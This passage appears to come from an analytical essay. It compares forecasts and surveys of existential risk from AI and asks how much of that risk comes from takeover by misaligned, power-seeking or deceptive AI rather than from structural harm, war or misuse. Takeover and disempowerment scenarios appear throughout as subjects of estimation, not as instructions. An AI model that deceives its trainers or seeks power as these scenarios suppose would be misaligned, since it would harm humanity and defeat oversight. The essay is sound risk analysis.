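Critch replied that he agreed about extinctions completed within the next decade, but that his industrial scenario could continue until 2050. His reply explains the timing but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the dangerous technology would still exist in the 2030s. If it killed everyone before the industrial scenario did, some of the 50 points would belong under war or misuse.

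Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. They would need to agree that extinction was coming and decide how to stop it, and AI could help with both. A gradual process would also give them years to act. If this is right, 77 per cent is much too high for a world where people have kept control of AI.

As a remedy, Critch proposes that countries coordinate permanently to protect industries that serve people, and he runs a healthcare company partly for this reason. Asked how people could enforce such protection without economic, political or military power, he replied that they couldn't and would have to keep some of that power. He gave about a 15 per cent chance that they would keep it.

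### A small takeover risk makes the rest look large

In 2025, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse an even higher share of a much lower total. He put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent, and the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future at about 8 per cent. If the two don't overlap, misuse makes up about 75 per cent of a total risk of 10.6 per cent.

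The 2.6 per cent comes from multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone wrong:

- People build superintelligent agents: 90 per cent.
- Ordinary training fails to align them: 30 per cent.
- More sophisticated alignment methods also fail: 30 per cent.
- No near miss leads people to shut the AI down: 40 per cent.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80 per cent.

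Small changes in these judgements have a large effect on the estimates. If each of the two alignment steps had a 50 per cent chance of failing, takeover risk would be 7.2 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent. The share of total risk from other dangers would fall from 75 to 53 per cent, even though those dangers would be no less likely.

Max Harms, another writer on AI risk, argues that this method gives too low a figure because it hides how the failures are connected. For example, if ordinary training fails because AI systems learn to deceive their trainers, later methods may fail for the same reason. A catastrophe might also happen without passing through all five steps. Forecasters who defend the method reply that people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event when they don't consider each condition it requires.

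The 8 per cent, by contrast, is a single guess. If multiplying several steps does push an estimate down, that could partly explain why other dangers seem to make up three-quarters of the risk.

Bentham's Bulldog says he agrees with the philosopher William MacAskill, who considers the existential risk from AI takeover high but not extremely high, at roughly 1 to 40 per cent. MacAskill lists human coups and concentrated power among other serious challenges, but his summary gives no figure for them. Combining his range with the 8 per cent from Bentham's Bulldog would put the share of the risk from sources other than takeover between 17 and 89 per cent.

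### What lies outside takeover

In all three breakdowns, the part outside takeover or loss of control includes deliberate harm.

| Estimate | Total | Outside takeover or loss of control | Labelled share | Deliberate harm it could include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | 24% | 52% | Terrorism, or a dictatorship someone sets up on purpose |
| Critch, 2024 | 85% | 50% | 59% | People choosing to replace humanity |
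| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | 10.6% | 8% | 75% | Attacks and coups |

None of the three says how much of this part comes from deliberate harm, so the shares in the table are upper limits on harm that needs neither malice nor goal-directed AI in the weak sense, and the true figures could be far lower. If half of Christiano's 24 points came from terrorists and would-be dictators, structural harm would make up at most 12 of his 46 points, or 26 per cent.

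Critch's estimate is the hardest to divide between structural harm and misuse, because the same 50 points cover both. They include an executive who automates a mine because competitors are doing so, without thinking about the long-term result, which is ordinary competition. They also include someone who automates it because they want humanity to die out, which is closer to terrorism.

Some of Christiano's dystopias may not be permanent either. One commenter imagined an immortal dictator using AI to hold all political power. Such a regime could be terrible for a thousand years and still end, in which case it would not have irreversibly damaged humanity's future.

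These upper limits don't apply under the strict reading. Some takeovers might involve AI that had learned harmful aims without searching over outcomes, like the chess network trained to capture pieces. Those takeovers would count under the strict reading, but all three forecasters would put them under takeover or loss of control. The limits also don't apply to structural causes in general, since a race could have led someone to build the AI that took over.

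### Estimates that leave structural harm out

Some well-known estimates can't provide a structural share because they count only one kind of catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

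| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
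| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5 per cent, though when he first published the report he considered anything from 0.1 to 40 per cent reasonable. He said he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't fit every premise, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent.

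The first premise requires AI that uses models of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and such a system fails the strict reading. The third and fourth premises require the system to pursue power its designers didn't intend it to have, so it fails the weak reading too. The estimate therefore gives no weight to catastrophes without goal-directed AI. Carlsmith's introduction says there are many other ways to worry about AI, including other existential catastrophes, so the omission doesn't mean he thinks they are impossible. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses the report as a representative account of danger from AI agents, which describes it better than calling it an estimate of AI risk as a whole.

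Competition can still have a counterfactual share of Carlsmith's estimate. The second premise is about incentives, which a race would strengthen. Suppose that ending all racing lowered the probability of this premise from 80 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else. The final estimate would fall from about 5.1 to 3.9 per cent. Racing would then account for a quarter of the estimate, even though the estimate covers only catastrophes that involve goal-directed AI.

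Ord's estimate is harder to interpret. In *The Precipice* he gave a one in ten chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* asks whether the estimate covers only AI that works against its operators, or also AI that makes catastrophic mistakes, serves malicious people, or pursues values people would reject on reflection. It might also include systems that cause structural harm as a side effect, for instance by making nuclear war more likely.

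Ord focused on an AI seizing control because he considered this the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, but it isn't clear whether his one-in-ten estimate includes them. If it doesn't, he may have considered them too unlikely to matter, or may not have estimated them.

Some structural harm from AI could be counted under other risks in his list, and so be missing from his figure for AI. He gave nuclear war about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that estimate might include a war that AI helped to start. He also gave a one in fifty chance to a mixed group of human-made risks that includes dystopian scenarios.

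### Estimates from 2026

Christiano has since published new figures for takeover, but not a full updated breakdown. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise or stable model.

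By November his one-year estimate had risen. He said on a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His view had changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also saw a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.

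Christiano also gave a figure of about 20 per cent in a public lecture that month. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him describing it as the chance that misalignment would stop people from going about life normally within a year. This includes harm to people from "collateral damage" as well as takeover, so it is compatible with the lower figure.

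These numbers can't replace the 22 per cent in the 2023 table, because that figure covered a much longer period, both before AI makes human labour obsolete and in the years afterwards. They also don't show whether Christiano's view of the other dangers has changed. If takeover risk in his breakdown doubled to 44 per cent and the other 24 points stayed the same, the share outside takeover would fall from 52 to 35 per cent. If faster progress also made war and dystopia more likely, the share might not fall.

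In the lecture, Christiano said that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise summarises the danger of going at full speed as a 50 per cent chance of disaster. This shows how much Christiano thinks speed matters, but it doesn't give racing's counterfactual share, because Ord's measure compares the present with a world with minimal racing, while Christiano's estimate is for a world with racing close to its maximum.

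Christiano's 2023 comments have the same limitation. He guessed that takeover risk would be about 50 per cent if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 22 per cent given realistic efforts. He added that a world with no effort was hard to define, since even a company trying to make a good product would do some safety work.

He told the lecture audience that an "AI accident" was the single most likely cause of death for most of them, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). He mainly meant an AI takeover, so a forecaster who saw only the word "accident" could wrongly classify the risk as one that needs no goal-directed AI.

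Other recent statements are even less detailed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He warned publicly that AI could kill all humans, but did not divide the figure by cause. Critch and Tsimerman list many routes to extinction in their 2025 taxonomy, but describe them as possibilities people can work to avoid, not as forecasts.

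Forecasts that cover short periods also tend to leave out slow dangers. Critch expected most industrial dehumanization to begin after 2030 and to take another decade or more to kill the last people. A one-year estimate would include almost none of that risk, even from someone who fully agreed with him. As forecasters focus on the next one to three years, takeover will make up more of the risk they report, even if they are no less worried about other dangers.

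## What surveys and forecasting panels say about the share

Three individuals' breakdowns are weak evidence of how much AI risk would remain without goal-directed AI. Surveys and forecasting panels collect the views of dozens or hundreds of people, but most ask only how large the risk is. A 2020 survey did ask researchers to divide existential risk from AI among several scenarios. Later surveys and panels either ask about much smaller disasters or give a total without a usable breakdown.

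### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible. A sixth option covered everything else.

| Scenario | What happens | Fits the weak reading? |
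|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people lose control of them | No |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and humanity permanently loses some influence | Poorly |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe | Yes |
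| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Yes |

On average, respondents gave each of the five scenarios between 15 and 18 per cent, and gave 25 per cent to "other scenarios". Clarke and his co-authors published this range but not the five separate averages, so readers can calculate only upper and lower limits for the structural share.

War is the only scenario on the list that is clearly structural and fits the weak reading of "no goal-directed AI", so the lower limit is 15 per cent. The upper limit is 18 + 18 + 25 = 61 per cent, which assumes that war and easy-to-measure goals each got 18 per cent and that none of the 25 per cent under "other" involved misuse or an AI with unwanted goals. Including easy-to-measure goals is generous, because that scenario fits the weak reading poorly.

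Both limits are probably a little too high, because the published averages add up to at least 103 per cent, perhaps due to rounding or because some people's answers didn't total 100. Scaling the averages to total 100 lowers the limits to about 13 and 58 per cent. Adding misuse, to include deliberate harm as well, raises the unscaled limits to 30 and 79 per cent.

The median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to the three scenarios with misaligned AI, which leaves about half for war, misuse and everything else. That remainder is close to the 52 per cent outside takeover in Christiano's 2023 breakdown. But respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

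Respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person thought it was at least 70 per cent likely to be the one responsible, and 64 per cent of respondents gave three or more of the options no more than 10 per cent each. So although the average split between scenarios was nearly even, few respondents gave a nearly even split themselves.

Averaging shares also ignores how much total risk each person sees. Suppose one researcher puts total AI risk at 40 per cent and considers a tenth of it structural, while another puts it at 2 per cent and considers four-fifths of it structural. Their average structural share is 45 per cent. But the first sees 4 percentage points of structural risk and the second 1.6, so structural harm makes up only 5.6 of their combined 42 points, or 13 per cent. Clarke and his co-authors asked only about shares in this survey, so nobody can correct for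 this from the published results.

The shares follow the survey's labels, so a reckless race that ended in a hostile superintelligence would count under superintelligence. The respondents answered before modern chatbots, before Critch published the production web, and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment. Some explained in comments what they meant by "other scenarios", and most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time. If the same researchers answered today, they might move much of that 25 per cent to gradual disempowerment, or they might be more worried about takeover.

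### Five-year chances of a smaller catastrophe

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of harm but has no question specifically about existential catastrophe. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

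The experts considered the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each category they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five categories, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where the paper's main text gives them.

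| Category | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The figure for misalignment is approximate because it is the sum of the reported 8-point fall and the 9 per cent that remained. It is about the same as the figures for power centralization and competitive dynamics, and the intervals are wide enough that the categories could easily be in a different order. Misalignment is one of 24 categories and not the highest, but this does not show that it is only a small part of AI risk, because the categories are not parts of a single total.

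Experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. These chances cannot be added to get the overall risk, because they total at least 180 per cent. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). If the categories all described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any one category. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and think the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats their warning against combining the figures.

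A single disaster could belong to several categories. For example, a company might rush to release a misaligned model before its rival does, and the model might use its hacking skills to shut down power across a continent. An expert could count this under competitive dynamics, misalignment or dangerous capabilities. The website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Such a race is a cause of harm, while misalignment and dangerous capabilities describe the system that does the damage.

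Different people also rated different categories. The 68 experts who rated competition may see more or less danger in every category than the 125 who rated misalignment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be particularly worried about their own subject. All the experts did, however, choose from the whole list the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. These choices measure concern rather than probability, and they didn't always match the experts' severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

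### How little counts as a catastrophe

Readers can learn little about existential risk from the Delphi study's figures, mainly because of its threshold for catastrophic harm. The study counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. Under the rating guide published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, experts consider ten kinds of harm and use the highest level that any of them reaches, so a disaster that killed nobody could count as catastrophic.

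A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, would meet the financial threshold, although nobody considers it a threat to humanity's future. The threshold was originally $10 billion, but the researchers raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

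The question also doesn't say whether the losses must come from a single event. One expert might add up five years of fraud losses, which would exceed $100 billion at just over $20 billion a year, while another might count only a sudden crash. It is also unclear how much of the loss from slow harms such as inequality should be attributed to AI. One reader of the results asked whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered all causes rather than only AI. If not, some experts were estimating how likely a disaster was in a world that uses AI, not how much AI adds to the danger.

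In the study's comparison of its two scenarios, mitigations cut the figure for competitive dynamics by nearly 60 per cent, misalignment by almost half and power centralization by about 40 per cent. Even with mitigations, five categories stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Experts often explained this with structural causes, such as the advantages of scale in computing and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. They seem to expect ordinary safety measures to do more to curb reckless development by companies than to change who owns AI.

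That comparison has limits too. The instructions described pragmatic mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organizations and governments, so one expert might have pictured a treaty and another better testing. Higher estimates also have more room to fall. And since both scenarios include goal-directed AI, the difference between them measures what experts expected a vague package of policies to achieve, not how much of the risk would disappear without goal-directed AI.

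### What changes when the threshold and the deadline change

Other forecasts give lower probabilities for greater harm. In October 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave an 80 per cent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave a 40 per cent chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage by the same deadline.

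In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered far worse outcomes. The participants were 80 experts, some of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. They made forecasts, argued for them in teams and could then revise them. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

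| Harm caused by AI | Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2030 was about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The people and dates differ, but much of the gap must come from the higher threshold for a catastrophe. The experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2100 was more than thirty times their figure for 2030, and four times their figure for extinction by 2100.

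These choices affect the structural share as well as the total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides existential risk into two parts, outcomes that come with a large-scale catastrophe and outcomes that don't:

total existential risk = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

where E is an existential outcome and C is the catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment can belong to the second part, since people could lose all influence without any mass death. A forecaster who answers a question about mass death leaves that part out.

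Suppose total existential risk is 10 per cent, with 6 points from outcomes involving mass death and 4 from peaceful disempowerment. If 1.5 of the 6 points are structural, a survey about mass death would suggest a structural share of 25 per cent. If the 4 peaceful points are also structural, the true share is 5.5 out of 10, or 55 per cent. The survey would also count disasters from which humanity recovers, which are not existential.

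In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed, and how much of the disagreement came from the questions they were asked. The median worried participant gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as a drastic fall in human well-being, the medians were about 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

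So the sceptics mostly rejected a sudden disaster this century, but many of them thought AI could eventually do enormous harm. A question about extinction by 2100 would miss slow structural harm. But the sceptics' higher figure may also reflect takeovers that they expect to come late. The wording also combined a longer period with a wider range of harms, so we can't tell how much each change mattered, or how much of the 30 per cent was structural.

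### Whether slow progress can stand in for AI without goals

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026, including separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

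| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The slow scenario seems to offer a way to estimate the share without a breakdown. One could argue that an assistant can't take over the world, so the 2 per cent risk that remains by 2100 must be risk that needs no goal-directed AI. That would be a fifth of the 10 per cent in the rapid scenario.

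A fifth could be too high, because the scenarios describe progress only up to 2030. Almost all of the 2 per cent falls after that date, since the figure for 2030 is 0.08 per cent. AI that was only an assistant in 2030 could be far more capable by 2060, and some of the 2 per cent could come from a takeover then.

A more serious problem, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction, is that the slow scenario removes AI's abilities along with any dangerous goals. A world without goal-directed AI in the weak sense could still contain obedient systems that run factories, command armies and design pathogens better than any human. Gradual disempowerment depends on AI that can replace people, so an AI that only assists them can't cause much of it, nor can it do much to cause a war that starts because one side can suddenly find every enemy submarine.

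Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 of the rapid scenario's 10 points come from takeover and 5 from wars and attacks in which AI did as people told it. Removing all unwanted goals would leave 5 points, or half the risk. Removing the abilities too might leave only the 2 points of the slow scenario. Someone who used the slow scenario as a substitute would therefore report a fifth instead of the correct half.

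The slow scenario is no better as a substitute under the strict reading, because an assistant can search over outcomes at runtime, as an obedient software agent does. Forecasters told to assume slow progress may also infer other things about the world, such as government restrictions on AI or a war that cut off the supply of chips. Either would change the risk for reasons unrelated to the AI's goals.

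For these reasons, slow progress is a poor stand-in for AI without goals. The fivefold difference in risk by 2100 is better evidence that capability matters. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. This shortage of time is a structural cause of risk, but it would make takeover more likely as well as war. The panel answered months before the run of mathematical results that helped change Christiano's mind about the coming year, so its members may now have different views on which scenario is more realistic.

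### The causes and comparisons the panel did report

The panel considered specific causes only for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

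Most of these causes fit the weak reading, and several can fit the strict one. An automated controller that misreads a sensor and overloads a power grid needs no goals beyond its instructions, and perhaps no search. But the same ranking may not hold for existential risk. A grid failure could kill 50 people in one cold night before engineers repaired it. A failure that killed 800 million would have to continue while people tried to stop it, and an AI that worked against them would be better at keeping the harm going than a faulty controller.

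The panel also estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, and the typical expert attributed 67 per cent of catastrophic risk to AI. Given slow progress, the typical share was about 30 per cent. These figures don't show how much of AI's part comes from takeover, misuse or structural harm.

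It is unclear whether the panel counted wars that AI made more likely as AI catastrophes. With rapid progress, the median figures leave 5 points for other causes (15 − 10). With slow progress, 2 per cent from AI and a 30 per cent share imply a total of nearly 7 per cent, which also leaves about 5 points. The calculation is rough, because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it suggests that the experts didn't expect rapid AI progress to add much to the risk they labelled as unrelated to AI. Either they counted AI-driven wars as AI catastrophes, or they thought such wars would rarely kill a tenth of humanity.

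The experts' explanations partly support the first possibility. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share saw dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war as largely separate from AI. Two experts could therefore expect the same nuclear war, started by a faulty AI warning, but one could count it as an AI risk and the other as a nuclear risk.

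The panel also forecast a harm that death counts leave out. Of the world's ten largest economies, only Russia and China are currently classed as authoritarian on a widely used index. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve surveillance, censorship and repression, all of which can happen with obedient systems. This isn't an estimate of existential risk, because a country can recover its democracy, but permanent authoritarian rule would be one of the most plausible structural or deliberate catastrophes without mass death.

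### Totals without a breakdown

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, asking 1,321 of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

Grace and colleagues asked a different group of researchers almost the same question, but specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. The median doubled to 10 per cent and the mean rose to 19.4 per cent, although both should have been lower because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Loss of control's share of AI risk therefore can't be calculated by dividing one median by the other, since the result would be 200 per cent.

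People often find a specific story more plausible than a general description that includes it, which may be what happened here. The same effect could distort any breakdown. If a survey describes three kinds of takeover in detail and puts all structural harm under "other", takeover will probably look more likely than it would if the survey described structural scenarios just as vividly. The 2020 survey had only three scenarios outside takeover, one of which was "other".

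Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent on a version of the 2023 question before the event began. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are more worried than average. The paper lists other possible reasons for the gap with AI researchers, including a change to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

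Specialists are also self-selected. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34 per cent, and individual answers ran from 5 to 95 per cent. The attendees didn't break down their estimates by cause.

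The attendees also differed in what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were left.

The attendees also rated whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to particular dangers, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Attendees who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

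These preferences show where attendees wanted the next dollar or researcher to go, not how they ranked the dangers. Someone could think misalignment the greatest danger and still want to spend more on a neglected one. One attendee said they had mainly rated how neglected each subject was. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. The top choice was also a deliberate seizure of power, so even a true ranking of the dangers would have been more informative about misuse than about structural harm.

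Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment argument, criticised the sample. He said the organisers had partly chosen people who already shared a set of ideas, then told them to read memos by some of the most central people in that group, including several that promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. In his view, presenting the results as the views of leaders in the field amplified opinions that were already prominent. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

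One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The organiser accepted that the group leaned towards one set of views. In the same discussion, another researcher named several groups that think differently, including one concerned with interactions among many AI systems and with society and politics. He placed Kulveit and himself in that group. Nobody asked attendees what share of the risk they would assign to structural harm, but if the summit had too few people from that group, their answer might have been too low.

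The newest survey does ask about causes, but its respondents are AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than those of human researchers. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely main cause from the four in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. The models chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of answers, an AI race in 10 per cent, organizational risks in 1 per cent and malicious use in almost none.

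Those percentages show what share of the models chose each cause, not how likely each cause is. If every model gave rogue AI a 40 per cent chance of being the main cause, and gave the other three 30, 20 and 10 per cent, all of them would choose rogue AI, even though they put the chance of a different main cause at 60 per cent. The categories also overlap, since the question's description of an AI race included AI systems that displace humanity.

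Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements. The answers probably repeat what people have written about AI risk, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Adding the models' answers to the human surveys would partly count the same opinions twice.
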